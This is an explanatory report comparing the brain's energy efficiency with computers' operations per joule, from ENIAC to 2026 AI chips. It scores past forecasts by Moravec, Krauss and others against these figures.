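# Forecasts of when computers would match the brain's energy efficiency, and how they fared

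## What it means for a computer to match the brain's energy efficiency

A computer's energy efficiency is the amount of computation it performs per unit of energy. Engineers have long compared it with the efficiency of the human brain, which uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. Since the 1970s, people and organisations have predicted when computers would match the brain's efficiency, or have tried to build ones that would. They include the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, the chip designer Carver Mead and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some wrote about energy directly, while others wrote mainly about speed and price but gave figures from which a reader can work out how efficient a brain-sized computer would have to be.

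### Operations per joule

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is one joule per second, so dividing a computer's operations per second by its power in watts gives its operations per joule. Engineers often call this performance per watt. For example, *Quantum dynamics for energetic advantage in a charge-based classical full-adder* (2022) gives 62.684 gigaFLOPS per watt for Frontier TDS, a test version of the Frontier supercomputer and the most efficient supercomputer of June 2022. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. One gigaFLOPS is a billion of these operations per second, so the machine did about 6.3×10^10 FLOP per joule.

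The brain's efficiency is calculated the same way. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts, its efficiency is 10^15 / 20 = 5×10^13 operations per joule, or 20 femtojoules (2×10^-14 joules) per operation. A computer that did 10^15 operations per second on 1,000 watts would match the brain's speed, but at 10^12 operations per joule it would be one-fiftieth as efficient.

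### The brain's power and the brain's operations

The 20 watts is the more certain of the two numbers in that division, because physiologists can measure how much fuel a brain uses. The classic method, which *Where Is the Oxygen?* describes, subtracts the oxygen content of the blood leaving the brain from that of the blood entering it and multiplies the difference by the blood flow. By the 1950s this had given about 50 millilitres of oxygen a minute, a fifth of what the whole body uses at rest. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, multiplied published rates per gram by the mass of a human brain and got 52.8 millilitres of oxygen and 468 micromoles of glucose a minute. A millilitre of oxygen corresponds to about 20 joules and a mole of glucose to about 2.8 million, so the oxygen figure converts to roughly 18 watts and the glucose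 figure to roughly 22.

Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, reviewed brain-imaging studies and concluded that the brain uses only about 5% more energy during goal-directed mental work than at rest. Writers pick different round numbers for the brain's power use. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a figure of 25 watts and others have used 10, which changes comparisons with computers by a factor of about two.

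Whether to count all of the brain's 20 watts is debatable, since much of the energy goes on upkeep. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) puts the energy used directly by a synaptic event, the arrival of one nerve pulse at one synapse (a junction between two neurons), at 26 femtojoules. Dividing the whole 20 watts among all such events gives a higher figure. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) did this in *More than MACs*, using an average of 0.7 pulses per neuron per second and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and the result works out at about 29 to 290 femtojoules per event. Counting all the energy seems fairer, because neurons would soon stop computing without upkeep, and a computer's power consumption also includes power that does no arithmetic.

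The brain's number of operations per second is harder to establish, partly because instruments are limited. Neuroscientists can record the pulses of only a limited number of neurons at once, and cannot record from all the synapses of even one neuron (Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, 2020). Even with perfect recordings, it would still be unclear what to count. Carlsmith's shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) compares the question to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. One can ask how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job, and Carlsmith's estimates answer that kind of question, without assuming that the brain does anything resembling a FLOP.

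Carlsmith's main calculation assumes that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 pulses arrive at synapses every second. It allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each arrival, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Better data could narrow the ranges for synapse count and firing rate, but the allowance of 1 to 100 FLOP is a judgement about how much detail a model needs, which a brain scan can't determine. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough, which is why the example above uses that figure. Published estimates span an even wider range.

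If the brain uses 20 watts, Carlsmith's range alone implies an efficiency anywhere from 5×10^11 to 5×10^15 operations per joule. Such uncertainty is why Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, complained that assuming an operation count for the brain and then computing an energy cost "will give you any answer you want". A predicted date means little without the forecaster's brain benchmark, which is the operation count and power they assign to the brain.

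### Instructions, FLOP and synaptic operations

Older forecasts often count instructions instead of FLOP, and give speeds in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one command to a processor, such as to add two numbers, copy a number from memory or jump to another part of the program. Many instructions are not FLOP, so there is no fixed rate for converting MIPS to FLOP per second.

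The term "synaptic operation" comes from neuromorphic hardware, chips whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses and usually communicate by pulses. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) defines a synaptic operation as a single addition. When a pulse arrives, the circuit adds the stored strength of that connection to the receiving neuron's running total. The corresponding step in an ordinary neural network is a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies an input by the connection strength and then adds the product. Chip makers usually count this as two FLOP. A pulse either arrives or does not, so the neuromorphic circuit can skip the multiplication. For one older generation of chip technology, the same paper gives the energy use as 0.9 picojoules for the addition and 4.6 picojoules for the multiply-accumulate.

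That is a fivefold gain in operations per joule, but the paper estimates that its pulse-based network uses about 70 times less energy than the same network run in the ordinary way. The remaining factor of about 13.6 comes from doing fewer operations, because most neurons are silent most of the time. A figure in operations per joule leaves out that saving. It can also overstate a chip's efficiency if the chip needs many synaptic operations to do the work of one multiply-accumulate. *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines* (2015) calls the two kinds of operation "not directly comparable" because how many of one replace the other depends on the task.

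Comparing the energy that a brain and a computer use for the same job would avoid these problems, because it doesn't require counting operations. Olin-Ammentorp made this comparison for language. A person speaking 200 words a minute with a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word, and the language models in the comparison, running on NVIDIA data-centre chips, used less. The result depends on the chips serving many users at once, which spreads the energy used to fetch the model from memory across those users. It also counts all the energy the speaker's brain uses while talking, including for seeing and balancing. Comparisons like this may be closer to what people care about, but the forecasters mostly stated their brain benchmarks in operations per second, so checking their forecasts requires counting operations.

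### Precision, and peak against sustained efficiency

Even two figures in FLOP per joule may not be comparable, because the energy a FLOP takes depends on its precision, the number of bits used to represent each number. Scientific computing traditionally uses 64 bits. Neural networks can use far fewer, and arithmetic on shorter numbers needs less circuitry and less energy. The speeds below show the effect on a single chip, the NVIDIA B200, an AI processor with a rated power of 1,000 watts. They come from Lenovo's product guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU*, and the last column compares each one with the 5×10^13 of the worked example.

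| Precision | Rated FLOP per second | FLOP per joule | Shortfall from 5×10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 3.7×10^13 | 3.7×10^10 | about 1,350 times |
| 16-bit | 2.25×10^15 | 2.25×10^12 | about 22 times |
| 8-bit | 4.5×10^15 | 4.5×10^12 | about 11 times |
| 4-bit | 9×10^15 | 9×10^12 | about 6 times |

The same hardware, drawing the same power, is 240 times more efficient in the bottom row than in the top row. At 64 bits it is less efficient than Frontier TDS was in 2022, presumably because NVIDIA designed it for low-precision work.

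It is unclear which row to compare with a brain. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate that one synapse stores 4.7 bits, which makes low precision look reasonable, although storing a number is not the same as doing arithmetic with it. But forecasters writing when 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic was normal were probably not thinking of 4-bit operations.

The choice of precision affects the measured rate of improvement as well as the measured efficiency. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) tracked NVIDIA's data-centre chips from 2016 to 2024 and found that the energy per operation fell by about 31% a year at 16 bits, which doubles efficiency every 1.9 years. At the lowest precision each chip supported, it fell by about 42% a year, which doubles efficiency every 1.3 years. Over a decade, these rates compound to gains of roughly 40-fold and 230-fold. Efficiency can even rise at one precision while falling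 at another. NVIDIA's specifications give its next chip, Rubin, nearly four times the B200's speed at 4 bits but a slightly lower speed at 64 bits (33 teraFLOPS against 37), and Rubin draws more power.

The B200 can skip some multiplications when a network's connection strengths include zeros in a regular pattern, a feature called structural sparsity. Manufacturers' ratings "with sparsity" count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, which doubles the 4-bit figure to 1.8×10^13 operations per joule. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists about 4×10^13 with sparsity, which is more than twice the figure calculated from Lenovo's numbers and close enough to the worked example to change a verdict on whether a computer matches the brain.

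These are all peak figures, which assume that every arithmetic unit on the chip is busy. Sustained efficiency, which is what a whole system achieves on real work, is lower for two reasons. The first is that the equipment around a chip also draws power. NVIDIA's DGX B200, a server with eight of these chips, is rated at 72 petaFLOPS (7.2×10^16 FLOP per second) of 4-bit arithmetic without sparsity and draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts. That is about 5×10^12 FLOP per joule, a little over half the figure for the bare chip.

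The second reason is that arithmetic units are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips. Allowing for this and for cooling, Sharma takes 10^12 FLOP per joule as a realistic figure for AI work in 2026. This figure, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, is below the 16-bit peak and even further below the 4-bit peak.

Sustained efficiency is the right figure to compare with a benchmark like Carlsmith's, which assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep all of the arithmetic hardware busy. Using a chip's peak efficiency instead counts operations the chip would never perform. Few forecasters said which kind of efficiency they meant, and for many machines only the peak is on record.

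### What a forecaster can fairly be held to

Statements about computers catching up with the brain are of three kinds, which are easily confused. A forecast of computing power per dollar gives the year in which some sum of money will buy a given number of operations per second, and it need not consider energy. A forecast of efficiency predicts operations per joule, or the power that a brain-equivalent machine will draw. A target is a level of performance that a research program aims to reach. Funders may choose a target because it is hard, and missing it does not make anyone's prediction false.

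A forecast about the price of computing can be converted into an implied efficiency, the operations per joule a machine would need to meet the forecaster's benchmark within the brain's power. Suppose a forecaster estimates that the brain performs 10^14 operations per second and predicts that a $1,000 computer will reach that speed by 2025. At the brain's 20 watts, the implied efficiency is 5×10^12 operations per joule. If such a computer goes on sale on time but draws 500 watts, it performs 2×10^11 operations per joule, 25 times too few to match the brain's energy efficiency. The forecast is still correct, because it was about price. Implied efficiency lets us compare different kinds of forecasts on one scale, but it should not count against an author who never stated it.

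Two questions are enough to score a forecast: did speed per dollar or operations per joule grow at about the rate the forecaster assumed, and did computers meet the forecaster's own benchmark for the brain when predicted? The second question uses the forecaster's benchmark even where a modern reader would choose another, because otherwise the result would depend mostly on which brain estimate the judge prefers. A forecaster may be right about the hardware trend and still miss the date, or be wrong about the trend and still get the date right because the benchmark was easy to meet. For a target, the question is whether the program reached the level it set, and when.

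The physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote in 2015 that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, compared with about 10 watts for the brain. The gap is a factor of 10^12, or about 40 doublings. Krauss assumed that efficiency would double every three years, so he forecast that computers would match the brain in 120 years, or around 2135. Sandberg quotes and criticises this forecast.

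The forecast assumed that efficiency would improve too slowly. Sandberg objected at the time that efficiency had historically doubled about every 1.6 years (Koomey's law), and the NVIDIA chips of 2016 to 2024 doubled theirs every 1.9 years at 16 bits. At that pace, 40 doublings would take about 75 years rather than 120. The forecast date is too far off to score, and Krauss did not say how many operations per second the brain does. Sandberg worked backwards from the average energy cost of an operation on the world's computers and got 4×10^20 per second, higher than most published estimates. On 10 watts, that implies 4×10^19 operations per joule, which is 800,000 times the figure in the worked example. That is a difference of about 20 doublings, so the higher benchmark accounts for roughly half of the 120 years.

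## How many operations per joule computers have achieved, 1946 to 2026

ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, was unveiled in 1946. It did about 5,000 additions a second on about 150 kilowatts, so each addition took about 30 joules. At its rated 4-bit speed, an NVIDIA B200 does 9 trillion operations per joule. That is more than 10^14 times as many operations per joule as ENIAC, although ENIAC added ten-digit decimal numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers.

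No single series of measurements covers the whole period from 1946 to 2026. Economists and engineers have reconstructed the efficiency of general-purpose computers up to the 2010s. Supercomputer owners have submitted measurements of their machines' efficiency at 64-bit arithmetic since 2007. Most of the evidence for AI chips comes from the manufacturers' own ratings.

### Koomey's law and its slowdown

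The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three co-authors assembled the longest of these series in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011). It runs from ENIAC to laptops of 2009 and includes early mainframes, minicomputers, the Cray-1 supercomputer and the first personal computers. The study drew on work by the economist William Nordhaus, who had measured the speed of very different machines in standardised operations per second. Koomey's team divided those speeds by the power each machine drew at full load. Efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years, and the results lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

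That rate multiplies efficiency by about 76 in a decade, and by about 10^10 between 1946 and 2000. It held while engineers moved from vacuum tubes to separate transistors and then to microprocessors. The standardised operation is a weaker part of the study, since it is neither a FLOP nor an instruction. In *Electrical efficiency of computing* (2018), a short summary of the trend, AI Impacts said it did not know how the researchers measured "computations". The series is therefore good evidence of how fast efficiency grew, but a poor source for a given machine's FLOP or instructions per joule.

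The 2011 study fitted one line to the whole period. When Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, described going back to the same data, the years after 2000 turned out to have a doubling time of 2.6 years. Sam Naffziger, an engineer at the chip maker AMD, then supplied the company's figures for 2008 to 2016, and they fell almost exactly on the slower line. (AI Impacts gives the two doubling times as 1.5 and 2.5 years.)

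Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule by which smaller transistors also needed a lower voltage. The energy a transistor uses to switch is proportional to its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it takes to fill it) times the square of the voltage. One generation of shrinking makes a transistor about 1.4 times smaller in each direction. While the rule held, this cut both capacitance and voltage by a factor of 1.4, so the switching energy fell by a factor of 1.4 cubed, or about 2.8. But at low voltages transistors leak current even when they are off, and in the early 2000s the leakage became too large for designers to keep lowering the voltage. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink cuts the switching energy by a factor of only 1.4.

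Doubling every 1.6 years from 2000 to 2026 would have multiplied efficiency by about 78,000, while doubling every 2.6 years would have multiplied it by about 1,000. Extrapolating the old trend in 2000 would therefore have given an estimate of efficiency in 2026 about 76 times higher than one that accounted for the slowdown.

Koomey and Naffziger argued that the slowdown matters less than it seems because most computers are idle most of the time. Manufacturers had greatly cut the power that idle machines draw, so efficiency in "typical use" was still improving quickly. The argument is sound for laptops but less useful for a comparison with the brain. The brain uses nearly as much energy at rest as during mental work, so the relevant figure for a brain-equivalent machine is its efficiency under load.

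### Supercomputers at 64 bits

The best measurements under load come from the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency. Its organisers take the machines on the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest known supercomputers, and divide each one's speed by the power it draws. The speed is the machine's result on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a very large set of linear equations to 64-bit accuracy.

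These are some of the machines that have led the ranking.

| Date | Most efficient machine | GigaFLOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | L-CSC, Germany | 5.27 |
| August 2015 | Shoubu, Japan | 7.03 |
| June 2022 | Frontier TDS, United States | 62.68 |
| November 2024 | JEDI, Germany | 72.73 |
| June 2025 | JEDI, Germany | 72.73 |
| November 2025 | KAIROS, France | 73.28 |
| June 2026 | KAIROS, France | 73.28 |

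The record for operations per joule rose 12-fold between November 2014 and June 2022, doubling about every 2.1 years. In the next four years it rose only 17%. At that pace it would take about 18 years to double.

Even the small gain from JEDI to KAIROS did not come from better technology. Both are BullSequana XH3000 systems built around the same NVIDIA GH200 chip (TOP500, 2024; TOP500, 2026). KAIROS is about two-thirds the size of JEDI, and smaller machines of the same design tend to score slightly better.

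The owners can also tune a run for efficiency instead of speed. TOP500's entry for KAIROS lists 3.05 petaFLOPS on 46.18 kilowatts for its fastest run, or 66 gigaFLOPS per watt. It also lists an "optimized" run of 2.45 petaFLOPS on 33.46 kilowatts, or 73 gigaFLOPS per watt, which is the figure used in the ranking. The optimized run was a fifth slower but used over a quarter less power. The difference in efficiency between the two runs is larger than the difference between the records of November 2024 and June 2026.

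The stall is partly a result of NVIDIA's turn to the low-precision arithmetic that AI companies buy, so it is weak evidence about what engineers could build if 64-bit efficiency were the goal. All ten leaders in June 2026 use NVIDIA's H100 or GH200 or AMD's MI300A, which were all on the market by the end of 2023. The H100 is rated at 67 teraFLOPS on 700 watts, or 96 gigaFLOPS per watt. Switching to the newer B200 would not help, because even its peak 64-bit rating per watt is only about half of what KAIROS achieves as a complete system.

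TOP500 (2026) reported no change among the ten fastest machines in its November 2026 list and only 27 new systems overall, the fewest ever.

The largest machines are somewhat less efficient than the record holders. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer, at 60.94 gigaFLOPS per watt. LineShine, the Chinese machine that overtook it in June 2026, achieves about 52 and draws about 42 megawatts.

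LineShine's figures also help explain the gap between peak and sustained efficiency. According to *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026), its LX2 processor does 60.3 teraFLOPS on 690 watts, or about 87 gigaFLOPS per watt. The machine has 13,789,440 cores, at 304 to a processor, so it contains 45,360 processors with a combined rating of about 31 megawatts. That is about three-quarters of the power it draws, and the rest presumably goes to the network, cooling and other equipment. IT-Online reports that the machine reached about 80% of its theoretical speed on HPL. Together, these two factors reduce efficiency to about 60% of the processor's 87 gigaFLOPS per watt, or about 52.

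A loss of 40% is mild, because HPL is an easy test for the hardware. It uses each number many times after fetching it from memory, so the arithmetic units are rarely short of data. On HPCG, a companion test that does only a few operations for each number fetched, LineShine has the highest score in the world at 22 petaFLOPS. If it draws about the same power on both tests, its HPCG efficiency is 5×10^8 FLOP per joule, or 1% of its HPL efficiency. HPCG may be a better guide to how much energy a simulated brain would need, because each synapse has its own strength and a pulse uses that value only once.

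Supercomputers are much more efficient when they use fewer bits. In another test, HPL-MxP, a machine does most of the work in low precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* notes that American machines with accelerator chips are more than nine times faster on this test than on ordinary HPL. LineShine, which has no dedicated low-precision circuits, is only 3.6 times faster. The largest ratio in IT-Online's report is 24.4, for SoftBank's CHIE-4. These are ratios of speed, but if El Capitan draws about the same power in both tests, its efficiency on HPL-MxP is about nine times its HPL figure, or roughly 5.5×10^11 FLOP per joule.

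### AI chips

The efficiency of AI chips has continued to rise. The table shows operations per joule for three generations of NVIDIA chips, calculated from the company's specifications. The figures are peak values and exclude the gains NVIDIA claims for sparsity.

| Chip | Rated power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 400 W | 7.8×10^11 | 1.6×10^12 (integers) | 3.1×10^12 (integers) |
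| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4×10^12 | 2.8×10^12 | not supported |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 2.25×10^12 | 4.5×10^12 | 9×10^12 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that leading AI chips were becoming about 40% more efficient each year, which doubles efficiency about every two years. *To Store or To Regenerate?* found a similar doubling time of 1.9 years for NVIDIA's chips at 16-bit precision between 2016 and 2024.

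The recent pace has been slower than either figure. From the A100 to the B200, 16-bit efficiency rose 2.9-fold in four years, doubling about every 2.6 years. Much of the faster growth before that came from NVIDIA's introduction in 2017 of tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. With them, the V100 reached 125 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, up from 21 for its predecessor, the P100, at the same 300 watts. Without that sixfold jump, progress at a fixed precision looks much like the slower version of Koomey's law.

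In a 2023 talk at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally explained how the company's chips had become about 1,000 times faster at running neural networks in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to more specialised instructions, 2 to sparsity and only 2.5 to smaller transistors.

This breakdown covers speed, but power also rose, from 235 watts for the K20X of 2012 to 700 watts for the H100. Leaving out sparsity and allowing for the threefold increase in power, operations per joule rose about 170-fold. The individual factors may not carry over exactly to energy, because a designer can use a better transistor either to run faster or to save power. Still, most of the decade's gain seems to have come from changing what an operation was and how the chip organised it, rather than from better transistors.

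Specialised instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic each time the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and collects the numbers it refers to. Dally put the overhead of these steps at about 30 picojoules per instruction, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by one 16-bit multiplication and addition. A tensor-core instruction does 64 multiplications and additions at once and uses about 110 picojoules for them, which reduces the overhead to about a fifth of the energy used for arithmetic. The A100 is rated at 312 teraFLOPS at 16 bits with tensor cores and 78 without, which is consistent with a large saving.

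Cutting overhead and shortening numbers, the two big sources of improvement, cannot deliver the same gains again. Once overhead uses a fifth as much energy as the arithmetic, removing all of it would save less than 20% of the total. Designers who have gone from 32 bits to 4 have halved the length of their numbers three times and can halve it at most twice more, to a single bit. Future chips will have to get more of their improvement from transistors, wiring and memory, where progress has been slower.

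### What AI systems achieve in practice

Training runs provide a check on the peak figures. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model released in 2024, took 3.8×10^25 FLOP and 30.84 million hours of H100 time. That works out to 3.4×10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, about 35% of its 16-bit rating, or 4.9×10^11 FLOP per joule at the rated 700 watts. With an allowance for cooling and the rest of the servers, the figure is probably closer to 3×10^11.

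Sharma's estimate of 10^12 operations per joule for AI work in 2026 is two to three times higher. This is plausible, since the B200 is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits and many developers now do much of their arithmetic in 8 bits or fewer, but it may be slightly too high for training.

### How much further conventional silicon can go

Almost all of these machines use CMOS, the standard way of building digital circuits from pairs of transistors. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated its efficiency limit in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). They added up the energy each FLOP requires to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, plus the energy lost to leakage. For switching, they started from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, then allowed for the considerably greater energy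 a transistor needs to work reliably. Their central estimate is 4.7×10^15 FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision, or about 0.2 femtojoules per operation.

That limit is about 520 times the B200's 4-bit rating, or nine more doublings, which would take about 17 years at 1.9 years each and about 23 years at 2.6 years each. Ho and colleagues described the limit as roughly 200 times the efficiency of current processors, which implies a higher efficiency for those processors than NVIDIA's dense ratings support.

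The estimate depends on uncertain inputs, such as how many transistors switch for one FLOP and how long the wires between them are, so the true limit could easily be several times higher or lower. It also applies only to conventional digital circuits. The worked example's 5×10^13 is about a hundredth of the estimated limit, but the top of Carlsmith's range, 5×10^15, is slightly above it. If the brain does that much computation, conventional chips may never match its efficiency.

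### Reference values for scoring forecasts

Checking forecasts stated in MIPS also requires an estimate of how many ordinary instructions a computer can execute per joule. The LX2's 304 cores run at 1.55 billion cycles a second. If each core completes two instructions per cycle, a reasonable guess for everyday programs, the processor executes about 9.4×10^11 instructions a second on 690 watts, or 1.4×10^9 per joule. Other equipment in the machine also uses power, so 10^9 is a reasonable round figure for a large computer. Phone processors, which are designed for long battery life, probably do several times better. The LX2 does about 60 times as many FLOP as instructions per joule, because a single instruction can operate on a whole row or block of numbers.

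The table gives the values to compare with each forecast. The 4-bit figure may soon be out of date, because NVIDIA's Rubin will be rated at roughly twice the B200's operations per joule if it draws about 2 kilowatts. A forecast that misses the 4-bit peak by a factor of two is therefore a close call, but one that misses the sustained figure by a factor of 50 is still far off.

| Type of computing | Operations per joule | Basis |
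|---|---|---|
| 64-bit supercomputer | 7.3×10^10 | Measured on KAIROS, June 2026 |
| 16-bit AI chip, peak | 2.25×10^12 | Manufacturer's rating for the B200 |
| 4-bit AI chip, peak | 9×10^12 | Manufacturer's rating for the B200 |
| AI system, sustained | about 10^12 | Sharma's judgement for 2026 |
| Ordinary processor instruction | about 10^9 | Estimated from the LX2's specifications |

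## Moravec's forecast from the retina

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec, then at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that computers costing about $1,000 would match the human brain in the 2020s. He estimated that this would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, by comparing the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, with the programs that let robots see. He did not predict how much power the computers would use.

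### From the retina to the brain

The retina processes images before it passes them on. About a million nerve fibres lead from it to the brain, and each one signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the retina refreshes all these signals about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in one patch. A computer doing the retina's job would therefore have to execute

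10^6 patches × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and scaled up in proportion to get 10^14.

Both the 100 and the 100,000 are rough estimates. Two years later, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) estimated that a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions and called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation". The 1998 paper describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. The brain is 30,000 times as large as that. A brain-to-retina size ratio of 100,000 would require a retina of 0.015 cubic centimetres.

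Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second works out to 1,000 for each of 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His benchmark is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together, so it is the same kind of estimate as Carlsmith's.

Moravec supported the figure with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so it was equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer, or a thirtieth of the brain benchmark. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were closely matched. But nobody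 had measured that fraction, and if the benchmark had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

### How the estimate and the date changed

Moravec had been making such estimates since the early 1970s. The table combines what he published at the time with his recollections in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Year | Operations per second | Basis | When, and at what price |
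|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Switching operations in the brain | About ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| 1976 | about 10^12 | Switching operations, checked against vision | Ten years, for $1 million |
| Late 1970s | about 10^12 | Unchanged | About 20 years, in a supercomputer |
| 1988 | 10^13 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 |
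| 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled up by volume | The 2020s, for $1,000 |

Only the 1976 version of the forecast deals with energy. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch on or off 1,000 times a second. Counting each switch as one bit gives 4×10^13 bits per second. He put the brain's power at 40 watts, twice the usual figure, which gives 10^12 bits per joule. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, processed about 8.5 million bits per second on 10 kilowatts, or 850 bits per joule. By this measure, the brain was more than a billion times as efficient.

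Single logic gates were far more efficient than whole computers. A standard gate of the time could switch 10^8 times a second on a thousandth of a watt, which is 10^11 bits per joule. Moravec concluded that this was 100 times less efficient than a neuron, and that the newest type of gate, which was 100 times more efficient than the standard one, was "on a par with neurons". But he had rounded the efficiencies of the standard gate and the neuron in opposite directions. By his unrounded figures, the standard gate was only ten times less efficient than a neuron, and the new one was ten times more efficient.

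Electronics had not matched the brain in 1976, because a computer has to switch a great many gates to carry out one instruction, as the PDP-10's 850 bits per joule shows. Moravec acknowledged this, but he thought engineers could in principle connect existing types of gate to do a brain's work with the same power, though he gave no date for that.

Moravec gave a date only for price. He expected the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that $1 million would buy human equivalence by 1986. He calculated that human equivalence would take about a million PDP-10s, and checked this against vision. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one simple filter to a million-pixel picture. He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 such filters a second, which would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He then reduced this to 100,000, because a computer need not apply every filter to every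 part of every picture.

That forecast failed badly. By Moravec's later figures, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990, so $1 million bought about a thousandth of the computing power he had said was necessary. In his 2004 account, Moravec omitted this forecast and recalled instead that he had imagined a project on the scale of Apollo, and that by the end of the 1970s it was clear no such project would happen.

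In the 1980s Moravec started again from the retina. In *The Universal Robot* he equated the retina with one Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time, and the whole brain with ten thousand of them. His 1988 book *Mind Children* gave the same estimate. He later explained that he had scaled up by neuron count. The counts in his 1998 paper, 10^8 neurons for the retina and 10^11 for the brain, would have given a ratio of only 1,000 and a benchmark of 10^12.

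For his 1998 estimate, Moravec scaled by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the benchmark tenfold but hardly changed the date. He had concluded from new price data that computing power per dollar, which had doubled every two years until 1980, was now doubling every year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes a little over three years.

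### The 1998 commentary

The journal also published readers' comments on the paper, with Moravec's replies. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted that a lack of speed was holding AI back, since many researchers thought their programs lacked knowledge. Moravec answered that most human know-how is unconscious and needs enormous speed and memory. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, had gone further in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), arguing that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. If McCarthy was right, as little as about 1 MIPS might be enough for intelligence. A 20-watt computer would then need only 50,000 instructions per joule, a level computers passed long ago.

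Anders Sandberg, who later criticised Krauss's forecast, disputed the scaling in the same commentary. He argued that Moravec should have compared neuron counts instead of volumes, because the tissues are built differently. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. This ratio is smaller than Moravec's and lowers the benchmark to between 10^12 and 10^13, so Moravec's estimate would be too large. Sandberg mistakenly concluded that it might be one or two orders of magnitude too small.

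Moravec replied that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two half the size, using the same materials and metabolic energy, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of neurons. Later evidence counts against the claim about energy. Herculano-Houzel found that the energy used per neuron is roughly the same across several rodent and primate species, although average neuron size varies. Her figures are averages for whole brains, so they don't settle how a retina compares with a cortex, but they make counting neurons look more reasonable than Moravec allowed.

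Sandberg also doubted that the retina is typical. It is a highly optimised, repetitive structure that has to be flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a comparable program for one. He thought that extrapolating from the retina could make his estimate for the brain either too high or too low. The retina may have evolved to pack in more computation because vision is important and the tissue must be thin, or better designs may have evolved elsewhere in the brain, where tissue need not be transparent.

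Sandberg's own rough alternative was a hundred times Moravec's benchmark. He divided the cortex into 10^8 columns of about 100 neurons, connected each column to 1% of the others, and assumed 100 pulses a second on each connection. That makes 10^16 pulses a second, or 10^10 MIPS if each pulse takes one instruction. The pulse rate is ten times the top of Carlsmith's later range for pulses arriving at synapses.

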